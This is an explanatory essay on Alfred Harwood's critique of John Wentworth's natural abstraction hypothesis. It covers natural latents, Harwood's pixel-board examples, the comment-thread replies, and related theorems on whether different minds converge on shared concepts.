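# Alfred Harwood's Critique of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis

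## What is the natural abstraction hypothesis, and what does Harwood deny?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world has compact summaries, such as "tree" or "temperature", and that very different minds will end up using roughly the same ones. It comes from John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Alfred Harwood disagrees in *Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, arguing that minds share concepts because the minds are alike and that the world has little to do with it.

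Alignment researchers care about the hypothesis because people want things that involve trees, cars and other people, and nobody knows how to specify them in terms of particles. If an AI system shares human concepts, researchers can hope to find those concepts inside it and use them to specify its goals. Otherwise, they have to teach it those concepts first or learn to interpret its unfamiliar ones.

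### What an abstraction is

A mole of gas contains roughly 6 × 10²³ particles. A full description would list every particle's position and velocity, which takes six numbers per particle, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ in total. Almost nobody who works with gases wants that list. If an engineer knows that a 25-litre tank holds one mole of gas at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law (PV = nRT) gives a pressure of about 100,000 pascals, close to that of the atmosphere. A few quantities (temperature, pressure, volume and the amount of gas) contain nearly all the information that helps to predict what the gas will do later.

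An abstraction is a summary that keeps some information about a part of the world, discards the rest, and still supports reliable predictions. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, explains why such a short summary can work for a gas, using the example of balls bouncing around a box without losing energy. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay fixed. But any small uncertainty about where a ball started grows with each collision, until the starting positions are useless for prediction. Because of this chaos, only the conserved quantities remain useful for prediction.

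A summary is only good for some questions, though. A street map of New York will get a walker from Times Square to Central Park but is no help with potholes. This creates a difficulty that Wentworth had already noticed in *Public Static* (2020), an earlier attempt to formalise abstraction. If an abstraction is just a summary that answers some chosen set of questions, then anything is an abstraction of anything, because one can always choose the questions to suit the summary. Wentworth's way out is to fix the questions in advance: they must concern things *far away* from the part of the world in question. Write X for that part, f(X) for the summary and Y for something distant. The summary is adequate if

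P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y far from X.

Once an observer has the summary, the full details of X add nothing to any prediction about distant things. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as points with a mass, position and momentum, because how matter is spread inside each star makes no practical difference at that distance.

"Far away" can be measured in causal layers rather than metres. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth described the world as a web of causes with layers nested around X, where anything inside a layer can affect the outside only through that layer. Distance is then the number of noisy layers a signal must pass through. This leaves open how far is far enough. Leon Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's programme, point out that the speed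 of a turning gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. Most of the abstractions people care about apply at some middle distance, but the mathematics covered in the review mostly concerned the infinite limit.

### One claim about the world, another about minds

Wentworth's 2021 statement of the hypothesis has two parts. The part about the world is *abstractability*: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. The part about minds is *convergence*: a wide variety of cognitive systems will learn approximately the same summaries and reason with them. Wentworth adds that these summaries are exactly the everyday concepts of human beings, which he lists separately as "human-compatibility". (The slides of one of his talks, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, have the milder "most human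 concepts".)

Abstractability is fairly safe to assume. A sled's speed down a hill could in principle depend on billions of variables, but experimenters get a repeatable speed by controlling perhaps a dozen. If such cases were rare, science would not work. Lang, Jenner and Chan call some version of the claim uncontentious, though they add that no theorem had yet shown the summaries to be low-dimensional.

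Even if the world abstracts very well, it does not follow that different minds will converge on the same abstractions. The gear's speed and temperature both matter to things elsewhere in the machine, while the jiggling of one particular atom does not, so a mind that studies the gear should ignore the atom. It could still track the speed, the temperature, or both. It could also track only a blend, such as three times the speed plus twice the temperature, and it would lose nothing if everything it needs to predict depends on that blend. Varying the three and the two gives a continuous family of short, accurate summaries, and the structure of the gear does not favour one over the others.

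That example is adapted from Lang, Jenner and Chan, who use it to show how much the convergence claim depends on. They say Wentworth has to assume that most minds draw on the same small stock of information, that this stock comes in roughly discrete pieces, so that speed and temperature are concepts but blends of them are not, and that general-purpose minds can learn any piece when it becomes relevant. Without the last assumption, two minds could each use only natural abstractions and still have almost none in common.

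A mind could also keep the right information in a form that no other mind would recognise. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth himself described a system that encrypts all its sensory input, works on the encrypted version and decrypts the output. It would behave optimally, but its internals would look like noise. He doubts that real minds are like this, because he expects selection (evolution, or the training of a neural network) to favour strategies that still work when circumstances change a little. He may well be right, but this is a premise about how minds come to exist, and it can't be derived from facts about gases or gears.

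The informal argument for convergence has some force. A mouse running from a cat doesn't need to know how each hair on the cat moves, because those effects fade before they reach the mouse. It does need to know the cat's position and direction, as would an animal with quite different aims. Wentworth makes the corresponding point about action: a mind that wants to change something distant can only do so through the few quantities whose effects persist over that distance. This greatly narrows the set of useful summaries, but it doesn't establish which of them a given mind will learn, or whether two minds will learn the same ones. To establish that, one would want what Wentworth calls a *selection theorem*, a proof that any system under a certain kind of selection pressure develops a certain property. In 2021 he wrote that he was not sure how the relevant theorems should be stated. In 2022 he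 told AXRP that his mathematics did not yet address which agents converge, and in March 2023 Lang, Jenner and Chan found no selection theorem that implied convergence in any form.

Agreement between minds is also not enough to show that a concept is natural, and this matters more for Harwood's case. Two copies of one program, given the same data, will form the same concepts whether or not the data have any meaningful structure. Agreement is evidence that a concept is natural only if it comes from the world rather than from similarities between the minds.

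One of Wentworth's favourite pieces of evidence is that a baby learns what "apple" means from one or two examples. For an image of a million bits, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting apples from non-apples, so a learner with no initial preference among them would need about 2^1,000,000 examples. The baby must therefore start with a very short list of candidate concepts. That list could come from the structure of the world or from the structure of human brains, and evidence from babies can't distinguish the two because all babies have human brains. Lang, Jenner and Chan accordingly treat similarity among humans as only weak evidence about minds in general.

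### Natural latents

Wentworth's formal version of a natural abstraction is the *natural latent*, which *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and David Lorell, 2025) defines in terms of probability. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that explains the observations but is not observed directly. For example, people can infer the bias of a loaded die from its rolls. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent over two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

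- *Mediation*: the parts are independent given Λ, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Whatever the parts have to do with each other goes through Λ.
- *Redundancy*: each part alone is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In practice a small error is allowable: the uncertainty that remains about Λ after an observer has seen one part, H(Λ | Xᵢ), must be at most some small ε.

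Their standard example is two well-separated chunks of a gas at thermal equilibrium, with temperature as Λ. To an observer who does not know the temperature, fast molecules in one chunk suggest fast molecules in the other. Once the observer knows the temperature, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in the other, so the temperature satisfies mediation. It also satisfies redundancy, because a thermometer gives the same reading in either chunk.

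A natural latent has to contain everything the parts share and nothing else. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), an earlier write-up that takes pressure and temperature together as the latent for a gas, has examples of summaries that fail each condition. If the summary also includes the result of an unrelated die roll, it still mediates, but the gas doesn't reveal the roll, so redundancy fails. If the summary includes only whether the gas is above 50 °C, either chunk of gas reveals it, but the chunks still share their exact temperature, so they are not independent given the summary and mediation fails. Often no natural latent exists. For two flips of a coin with unknown bias, the bias mediates, but a single flip is very poor evidence of the bias, so redundancy fails.

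A large part of the appeal of these conditions is that neither refers to anyone's goals or senses. They do presuppose a division of the world into parts, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that the minds being compared can agree on one. Lang, Jenner and Chan had earlier shown why such an assumption is needed. If two particles on a line are either both on the positive side or both on the negative side, their positions share information about which side they are on. Physicists just as readily describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and under that description there is no redundant information. So whether a natural latent exists depends on both the world and how it is divided into parts. Harwood takes up the further question of whether any particular mind will use that latent.

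### What Harwood claims

LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page dates Harwood's post to 4 November 2024. He wrote it during a fellowship in agent foundations, the branch of alignment research that looks for mathematical accounts of agents, goals and world models. Alex Altair ran the fellowship on a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which had also paid for Wentworth's 2021 project. According to Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025), there were four fellows, and members of the group read Wentworth's posts on natural latents together. Harwood wrote the post because he felt he had explained his doubts badly in a conversation with Altair and other fellows. When it was nearly finished, someone pointed him to Martín Soto's write-up of a February 2024 conversation with Wentworth, which discusses similar issues. Harwood published anyway because he approached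 the problem differently.

Harwood targets a sentence from Callum McDougall's 2021 summary of the hypothesis. McDougall says that some abstractions, meaning fairly compact summaries that help with prediction, deserve to be called natural because "a wide variety of cognitive systems" can be expected to end up with them. This is looser than Wentworth's own statement. It requires only that some such abstractions exist, not that they are the ones humans use, and it doesn't define "wide variety". But convergence is still central to it, so Harwood is criticising a main part of the hypothesis.

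Harwood thinks the sentence is false. Where minds do converge, he writes, the convergence is "almost entirely due to similarities present in the systems themselves" and not to a fact about the world. This is a strong claim about how much each factor contributes, but Harwood offers no way to measure the two contributions. His method is to keep the world fixed, change something about the mind, and see whether the abstraction survives.

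The post's title suggests a broader denial than this. Harwood thinks a defender could retreat to the position that the universe abstracts well, and even determines an objective set of abstractions, but that most minds won't necessarily use them. He reads much of the technical work on natural abstractions as support for that position, and he does not dispute it. Nor does he argue that minds can impose whatever categories they like on the world. In the discussion under the post, he described a pattern that had puzzled him. When he said that many systems fail to share abstractions, the other person would agree that this was obvious, then keep defending the hypothesis by talking about some other feature of it. One would expect this if people use the same name for abstractability and convergence.

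In Harwood's comparison with physics, general relativity may objectively be the right way to think about gravity, but it doesn't follow that every intelligent agent will come to believe it. An agent might have no interest in gravity, live before anyone had developed the mathematics, have a brain that can't cope with the theory, or pursue only goals for which Newton's mechanics is good enough. Harwood says that to show that agents will share an objective set of abstractions, someone would have to prove that the set is also the most useful, in some sense definite enough to test.

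## How does Harwood argue that abstractions depend on the observer?

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood asks when a difference between two cognitive systems' abstractions would count as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. He goes through cases in which two systems plainly would use different abstractions. Each time, he expects defenders to call the case unfair because the systems had different senses, surroundings, pressures or goals. Accepting these objections limits the hypothesis to systems that are similar in all four respects, and Harwood doubts that these still amount to a "wide variety" of minds.

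The argument depends on whether defenders need all four conditions, and Harwood is mostly guessing at what they would say. One commenter who responded to each condition accepted outright only the need for similar surroundings.

### Senses and surroundings

Harwood imagines two systems with identical goals that explore the same place, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera. Only the first system's model of the world ends up with a concept of blue. He thinks hardly anybody would treat this difference as a discovery about the world, since it comes from the cameras. He suspects that one could prevent a system from forming any given abstraction by limiting its senses enough.

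The commenter replied that senses don't have to match, although the more they differ, the more capable the systems must be before they converge. Human eyes can't detect infrared, microwaves or radio, yet people came to use all of these as concepts. Harwood could answer that people needed instruments, which made their observational apparatus more like that of a creature that senses infrared directly. But people worked out how to build those instruments from what they could already observe, so the senses a system starts with matter less if it can extend them. Even someone with only a black-and-white camera could discover colour by putting filters over the lens. Some early photographers made colour pictures by combining black-and-white exposures taken through red, green and blue filters.

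Blind people are a real case similar to Harwood's second system, and they understand colour. Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* describes a Johns Hopkins experiment by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say bananas are yellow, and quite a few thought polar bears are black, to absorb heat. But they agreed with sighted participants about how likely two bananas, or two stop signs, are to have the same colour. They also made the same judgements about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as a spiky green gem. Bedny hypothesises that blind people learn this through conversation and reading. If so, they get the concept from people who already have it, and the experiment can't show that a mind without colour vision would develop the concept of colour on its own.

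Having a concept is also different from relying on it. This matters because Harwood attacks the version of the hypothesis in which minds converge on *using* the same abstractions. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers how strongly people experience 100 things through each sense. The groups' ratings for vision did not differ significantly, but the blind group rated touch at an average of 3.35 out of 5, compared with 2.74 for the sighted group. Speed and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups.

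Harwood's extreme case is a blind and deaf person with only a sense of smell, who would presumably form different abstractions from a sighted person who can't smell. Another commenter objected that deafblind people can handle all the abstractions that others can, citing Helen Keller and Tadoma, a method of following speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face and throat. But these examples rely on touch, which Harwood's imagined person doesn't have, and Keller was 19 months old when she lost her sight and hearing. Costain and Rose (2026) report in *Bodily-sensory modalities are linguistic modalities* that most people who are deafblind from birth or their first year are effectively deprived of language. This doesn't prove Harwood right either, since most of them also have other disabilities, and a person without a language may still have many concepts.

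Harwood and the commenter agree that systems need to interact with mostly the same environment for the hypothesis to apply. An inhabitant of North Sentinel Island, whose people have almost no contact with the rest of the world, probably has no concept of a laptop. Harwood says this would be evidence against the hypothesis only if the islander moved to a city, worked as a programmer, used a laptop ten hours a day and still lacked the concept.

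### Memory and goals

Harwood's third condition is similar selection pressure, which he says includes physical limits such as memory and processing speed. He writes that a tarantula probably has no good concept of Bulgaria and wouldn't get one from lectures on Bulgarian history.

His more careful example is a game on a board of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white. The player sees all 36 pixels at once. It can move a cursor one pixel up, down, left or right, and flip the colour of the pixel under the cursor. After a million time steps, it scores one point for every black pixel in the top half and one for every white pixel in the bottom half. Then a new game begins, with a random board and the cursor in the top left corner. A million steps is far more than the player needs, because the cursor can visit every pixel in 35 moves and correcting the board takes at most 36 flips.

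A lookup table can play perfectly by using separate rules for each pixel. For example, one rule flips the pixel at (1,1) if it is white and moves the cursor on, and another just moves the cursor on if the pixel is black. The table needs 72 rules. A program that sorts the pixels into "top half" and "bottom half" needs only four, plus a definition of the halves. Harwood argues that training with a heavy penalty on long programs would produce something like the short program, while training without the penalty might produce the table. Two systems with the same world, senses and goal would then differ in whether they had the abstraction.

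The commenter denied that systems need similar pressures or goals to converge, provided that they have reason to develop general-purpose capabilities and do so. In the commenter's view, a failure to converge under different pressures would be one of the standard ways to falsify the hypothesis. The lookup table is a weak example of such a failure, though, because it uses more memory to do without the concept of "top half" and doesn't contain a competing concept.

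Harwood uses animals to argue that an observer's abstractions depend on its goals. Mice presumably have a concept of the vibrations a cat makes as it approaches from behind, and honeybees have one of the dance another bee uses to report flowers 40 metres away. People have no use for either concept. Defenders of the hypothesis might say that people can easily learn what the dance means, which shows that very different minds converge. Harwood replies that he would learn it only if he placed some value on understanding bees, and that even the people who did value this needed years of study. He wishes people would stop saying that minds "naturally converge" if they do so only when one sets out to understand the other.

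Another commenter argued that distance is natural even though the metre isn't. Other cultures have used yards, cubits and stadia, but people in any culture would find trees taller than grass. Bees don't use metres either, and the commenter wondered whether their dance might have more to do with effort, after the AI model Claude suggested, with low confidence, that the distance at which bees switch to the waggle dance depends on energy.

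Earlier experiments on what the dance measures had ruled out energy use and pointed to optic flow, the movement of the scene across the bee's eyes. Menzel and Galizia (2024), in *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation*, had bees fly through a tunnel 6 metres long and 11 centimetres wide, whose black-and-white patterned walls produced a lot of optic flow. Bees that had never explored the area danced as if they had flown 262 metres. Bees that knew the area and could see its landmarks through the mesh roof gave only round dances, which signal food close to the hive. In another test, the tunnel stood 321 metres from the hive and screens hid the landmarks. Bees that knew the area signalled 481 metres.

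A bee's basic measure of distance depends on its eyes and on how close the walls are, much as Harwood would expect. But when a bee has learned the landscape and can see it, the distance it signals in its dance is much closer to what a surveyor would measure. If the dance is a fair guide to what the bee represents, knowledge of the world brought a very different animal nearer to the human concept of distance.

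### Two goals on one board

Harwood admits that the bee example is messy, because bees differ from people in their senses and brains as well as their goals, so he returns to the pixel game and changes only the goal. System A's goal is still a board with the top half black and the bottom half white. System B's goal is a board with the outer rim white and the inner 4-by-4 square black. Both systems observe the same board under the same constraints, and neither has room for a lookup table. Harwood did not train the systems, but he predicts that A will form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", that B will form "outer rim" and "middle square", and that A will have no use for B's categories.

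| Part of the board | Pixels | A wants | B wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half, inner square | 8 | black | black |
| Top half, rim | 10 | black | white |
| Bottom half, inner square | 8 | white | black |
| Bottom half, rim | 10 | white | white |

The two divisions are statistically independent. The inner square contains 16 of the board's 36 pixels, or 4/9, and 8 of the 18 pixels in the top half, which is also 4/9. Knowing that a pixel is in the top half therefore doesn't help someone predict whether it is on the rim. The goals are also unrelated. A and B want the same colour for 18 pixels and opposite colours for the other 18, so a board that A has finished perfectly is worth 18 points to B, the same as a random board on average.

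Harwood's prediction is plausible but not certain. A system could store A's target picture as 36 bits, one for each pixel, and flip any pixel that differs from it. That program is short and contains no concept of a top half. Whether training would find the halves depends on how finely it penalises program length.

Harwood doesn't apply Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions for a natural latent to his board, but the analysis is short. If every pixel starts black or white at random, independently of the others, then splitting the board in any way gives two independent parts, X₁ and X₂. By redundancy, an observer must be able to work out the latent from either part alone, so f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither ever varies, so the only exact natural latent is a constant, which contains no information. Neither the number of black pixels in the top half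 nor the number on the rim qualifies.

The starting board has no shared structure for a mind to discover, and the player has nothing hidden to infer because it can see every pixel. In such a world, one would expect goals to supply the categories. The game is a good illustration that goals *can* create categories, but it doesn't refute the claim that some natural abstractions exist, because A's and B's categories were never natural by Wentworth and Lorell's definition. The two systems also have a good deal in common, since both must track the cursor's position and know what a flip does. This is weak evidence of convergence, because the game gives both of them the cursor's position, but a fair comparison has to include it.

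The commenter who discussed the metre thought the answer depends on what counts as nature. If nature is only the board, none of the four categories is natural, because they all come from the utility functions. If nature includes the player or its goal, each system's categories are natural while that system is playing. The commenter then imagined both systems on the same board. If A is capable enough of learning, it should now acquire B's categories, "outer rim" and "middle square", because it has to predict B. The commenter called this a clean counterexample to Harwood's claim that systems need similar utility functions to converge.

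A would benefit from B's categories. The two systems have different target colours for 18 pixels, and since only the final board counts, it would help A to predict which of those pixels B will flip in the last few moves. (A cruder player could keep correcting whatever was wrong, with no model of B.) The test for natural latents also gives a different result once someone has played. Suppose an observer finds a finished board and doesn't know whether A or B, playing alone, produced it. Either the left or the right half is enough to tell, because each contains nine of the disputed pixels. Once the observer knows who played, neither half gives any further information about the other. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent over the two halves, on a board that had only a trivial one before the game.

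This defeats the claim that convergence requires similar goals. Harwood's reply about the bees doesn't work here, because A doesn't value understanding B and learns B's categories only to get a better score. But "outer rim" matters on this board only because B cares about it, so if B leaves, A has no reason to keep the concept. The two-player game makes B's goal part of A's environment, so it supports convergence between minds that have to deal with each other, but not the idea that the board itself has natural parts.

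### Four ways to save the hypothesis

Harwood closes with four options for defenders of the hypothesis, which they could combine. The simplest is to write all the conditions into the hypothesis, so that it covers only systems with similar senses, environments, pressures and goals. He warns that this comes close to what he calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", on which systems converge if they are "exactly the same in every respect". The warning is fair, but similar systems can still differ in many ways, and Harwood admits to using "similar" loosely. For example, a condition requiring only that systems' senses let them eventually detect the same things would still cover many minds.

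Alternatively, defenders could say that the abstractions in his examples were never the natural ones. Harwood would then want to know which abstractions stay the same when an observer's senses, pressures and goals change. Commenters suggested the counting numbers, "underwater", "empty" and "full", "heavier", atoms and food, among others. Menzel and Galizia cite bee experiments that provide some evidence for number and distance. Bees learned to fly past a row of landmarks to a feeder. When the experimenters changed the spacing, bees flew both to the original distance and to the place after the original number of landmarks.

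Harwood writes that if he were in a combative mood, he would ask for any abstraction and then create a system that lacks it. He surely could, since a thermostat, for example, has no concept of number. But the hypothesis requires only that a wide variety of minds share some abstractions, so one exception to each abstraction wouldn't refute it. Harwood would need to show that the exceptions are common.

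A third option is to measure similarity. Altair suggested to Harwood that a small change in a system's utility function might change its abstractions only slightly, and that changing them a lot might take an exponentially different utility function. Harwood found this promising and asked whether anyone had worked on it. Choosing the measure is difficult. In the pixel game, for example, the number of pixels on which two goals disagree would be a poor measure. A and B disagree on 18 pixels, but a system that wanted the top half white and the bottom half black would disagree with A on all 36 and still use exactly the same categories.

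Harwood also accepts that one might set aside very strange utility functions as contrived, but most possible goals on the pixel board are strange. There are 2³⁶ possible target pictures, about 69 billion, and in any fixed language fewer than one in 500 of them can be described in 26 bits or fewer. To dismiss the rest, a defender of the hypothesis needs a reason to think real systems tend to have simple goals.

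The remaining option is to claim only that objective abstractions exist, not that most minds must use them. Harwood suggests that someone could then try to recover convergence by proving that no agent can maximise a utility function better than a random strategy unless the function is expressed in natural abstractions. If the proof succeeded, agents with unnatural goals could exist, but they would fail, so every successful agent would have to use the natural abstractions.

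This is false on Harwood's board. A, B and a system with any of the other targets can all get perfect scores, because the player can see and change every pixel. The idea looks more promising for a gas, because an agent that controls only the temperature and volume of a tank cannot control where a chosen molecule will be an hour later. A proof of the kind Harwood wants would therefore need assumptions about how much of its environment an agent can observe and control. Later theorems about capable agents are relevant to what those assumptions could be.

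## Would capable agents be pushed towards the same abstractions whatever their goals?

Wentworth answered Harwood's conditions one by one in the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*. He thinks capable agents would be pushed towards the same abstractions if their goals and the pressures on them reward general-purpose capabilities, and if the agents actually develop those capabilities.

### Cheap and correct reasoning

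According to Wentworth's reply, any environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. A fully general agent must be able to use nearly all of them, though it may learn some only when it needs them. A weaker or narrower agent typically uses only a few. Two weak agents are more likely to use the same few if they have similar senses or goals, so Wentworth can accept most of what Harwood says about bees, mice and tarantulas.

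Discreteness makes the hypothesis informative about weak agents. In the gear example, one agent might track the gear's speed and another its temperature, but Wentworth doesn't expect agents to track a continuum of blends of the two. Lang, Jenner and Chan had said he needed to assume this discreteness.

Harwood checked his understanding with an extreme case, an agent that wants particular atoms in exact positions. He asked whether it would still end up using the natural abstractions because the universe leaves it no other way to achieve its goals. Wentworth agreed, except that he thought there were other ways. A capable agent could, for example, simulate the world at the quantum level, but it might need exponentially more computing power, exponentially more training, or both. When another commenter suggested that some abstractions simply take less computation than others, Wentworth replied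 that "reasoning which is both cheap and correct routes through natural abstractions." An agent can instead reason at a lower level, which is correct but takes more computation, or use an abstraction that doesn't match the world and make bad predictions.

Harwood replied that this made sense. He had been trying to say something similar about constraints, since a system with unlimited computing power has less need of abstractions. He accepted the explanation of what the hypothesis claims, but didn't say that he now believed the hypothesis. Still, the exchange weakens his argument about selection pressure, because if the only pressure agents must share is a limit on computing power, nearly all real minds share it.

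The proviso about capability could make the hypothesis impossible to refute. If an agent counts as general only when it can use the natural abstractions, then general agents share them by definition. Harwood had a related complaint about people who accepted his examples of non-convergence but didn't count them as evidence. He suggested to one commenter that everyone stop using the hypothesis's name and discuss what is true, and he asked what would count against it. The commenter answered that it would count if different AI systems represented reality differently, and added that the hypothesis holds under restricted assumptions and the question is how restricted they are. Wentworth's test, whether capable agents with different goals converge, is clearer, but it works only if someone can measure an agent's capability without looking at its abstractions.

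### One particle in a gas

Martín Soto had raised a case much like Harwood's atoms example in his February 2024 conversation with Wentworth. Soto suggested that people find the pressure of a gas useful because they care about large-scale effects, so an agent that cared only about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it. Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume would still be natural, because together they contain nearly everything an observer can learn from the gas now about its state some time later, which includes the particle's position. Soto objected that knowing the pressure doesn't help anyone find the particle.

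They are both right, because a summary can be complete and still contain things an agent doesn't need. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a certain molecule will be in the left half of a sealed tank in an hour. The chance is 50% whether the pressure is one atmosphere or two. An agent that keeps only the pressure, temperature and volume loses nothing by ignoring the other details, so the summary is adequate in Wentworth's sense. But the agent could forget the pressure too and predict just as accurately. Wentworth mentioned a more extreme case, in which an agent cares only about the tenth most significant binary digit of a particle's position. That agent can't predict the digit better than chance, so it needs no abstractions.

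Wentworth's main answer was that agents can't choose which large-scale facts to track. Their observations determine what they can distinguish, and because of chaos they would need extremely precise observations to follow one particle. They can choose only what else to discard. Soto concluded that an observer with different senses or different goals might have different natural abstractions, and Wentworth agreed. So nine months before Harwood's post, Wentworth had accepted that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can detect.

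### Goals that arrive late

Soto then asked why this didn't worry Wentworth, given that an AI might develop very alien goals. Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence, namely those where the agent doesn't learn exactly what it has to do until late. He compared this to a board game or video game that reveals its winning condition only near the end. Until then, a good player gathers resources and information and builds tools that would help with almost any winning condition. An agent under such pressure would learn many natural abstractions in advance and become good at picking up new ones.

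Wentworth thinks that although nobody tracks every object in the world, people could learn basically any natural abstraction if they had to. He expects the same of any AI that is both dangerous and highly useful. Soto added that as agents build instruments and extend what they can track, their senses and original goals should matter less. He found this reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments for it.

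Learning a goal late pushes agents towards the same abstractions only if preparing beforehand helps. It doesn't help in Harwood's pixel game, where a player who learned the target 71 steps before the end could still get a perfect score. Even where preparation helps, the argument mostly supports the claim that capable agents *can* learn each other's concepts. Harwood is criticizing a different claim, that they converge on *using* them.

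Two agents that could learn the same abstractions could still use very different ones. Suppose an environment has 10,000 natural abstractions, and each agent can learn any of them but uses only 1,000. If the agents picked at random, they would have about 100 in common. Wentworth expects much more overlap by default, because a general agent will probably already track the most broadly relevant abstractions, which are useful for many goals. But the late-goal argument doesn't establish how many abstractions are broadly relevant, or whether they are the same for agents that expect different kinds of goals.

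### When one agent's concepts contain another's

Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem that does not involve goals. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two chunks of gas. The theorem needs three assumptions.

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about the rest of the world.
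- They agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂.
- Each agent's latent variables satisfy mediation: they make X₁ and X₂ independent.

Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's latents, whichever ones he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

To prove this, suppose that Alice's latent is temperature, which she can work out from either chunk of gas. Given Bob's latents, the chunks are independent, so their temperature readings must be independent too. But the two readings always agree, so neither can vary once Bob's latents are fixed, as with the independent pixels on Harwood's board. Bob's latents therefore determine the temperature. For the other direction, Bob can use the complete state of X₁ or the complete state of X₂ as his latent, because each mediates trivially. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's latent in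 both cases, she must be able to compute it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median, which is in effect whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. By the theorem, the coin's bias then determines that median to within about 0.12 bits.

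The theorem is a good answer to the idea that agents with different goals must have different concepts, because it holds whatever Bob wants. If his latent is natural too, each agent's latent is a function of the other's, so they have the same concept under different labels. The theorem also gives some support to the idea that abstractions are discrete, because a given pair of parts has at most one exact natural latent, apart from relabelling.

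However, two of the theorem's assumptions resemble Harwood's conditions. One is that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, which they can hardly do unless their senses and surroundings are similar enough where those observables are concerned. The other is the mediation assumption, which requires Bob to model everything that connects the two parts. An agent whose goals never involve that connection may have no reason to model it, so goals can affect whether the theorem applies even though it doesn't mention them.

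An agent can also have access to a concept without using it. If Bob's latent is the complete state of X₁, he stores the position and velocity of every molecule in one chunk. Alice could calculate the temperature from this, but Bob may never do so. Wentworth and Lorell write that convergence wasn't their main focus, but they offer two intuitions about it. A natural latent contains the least information that any mediator can, so an agent that has to predict one part from another through a narrow channel will tend to represent it. It also contains as much information as any redundant latent can, so an agent that has to cope when individual inputs fail will tend to track it. Both intuitions depend on selection pressures, which many minds probably face.

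Harwood later worked on natural latents himself. The theorem about Alice and Bob uses the strict, or deterministic, form of redundancy, in which each part reveals the latent. A looser, stochastic form requires only that once an observer has seen one part, the other adds no information about the latent. Temperature combined with an unrelated die roll meets the looser requirement but not the strict one. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one that is nearly as good also exists, and they published a proof in August 2025.

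Harwood and Jeremy Gillen studied the proof to improve its error bound. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they report finding a fatal flaw in one step after about 20 hours. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples and showed that the error in that step could be unlimited. They couldn't prove the conjecture, but they still believed it. In their numerical searches, the total error of the best deterministic latent was at most about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. A new proof appeared in August 2026. The flaw never affected the theorem about Alice and Bob, which doesn't use the stochastic form.

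### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Wentworth's proviso needs a measure of general capability that isn't defined in terms of abstractions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) provides one based on the range of goals an agent can achieve. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action has a fixed probability of leading from one state to another. The agent always knows the current state, and some sequence of actions can take it from any state to any other. It receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing any one of several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent is competent up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

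Richens and colleagues prove that for n greater than 1, an outsider can estimate every transition probability P just from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

An outsider can estimate a probability by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. To find out how likely a button is to open a door, for example, the outsider asks the agent to make the door open either at most 20 times in the next 100 presses or more than 20 times. Each option requires a different first action, so the agent's first move shows which one it is attempting. The outsider repeats this with other thresholds in place of 20, and the threshold where the agent switches from one option to the other gives an estimate of the probability. If the true probability P is 0.5 and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible, the error is at most about 0.075 at depth 101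 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001.

The result holds however the agent was built or trained. Any two agents that are competent enough in the same environment must contain nearly the same world model, in the sense that an outsider could recover it from their behavior. Richens and colleagues also prove that the range of goals matters. If an agent is optimal only at goals that its next action will settle, its choices can't be used to usefully bound any transition probability. Both results fit Wentworth's proviso well.

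But agents that have world models don't necessarily share abstractions. The model in this theorem is a table of probabilities for moves between individual states, so it doesn't summarise those states. On Harwood's board, it would include what happens when a player flips a pixel, but not whether the player thinks in halves or in rims. The theorem also compares agents that can each pursue every goal in a large set on request, rather than agents that want different things.

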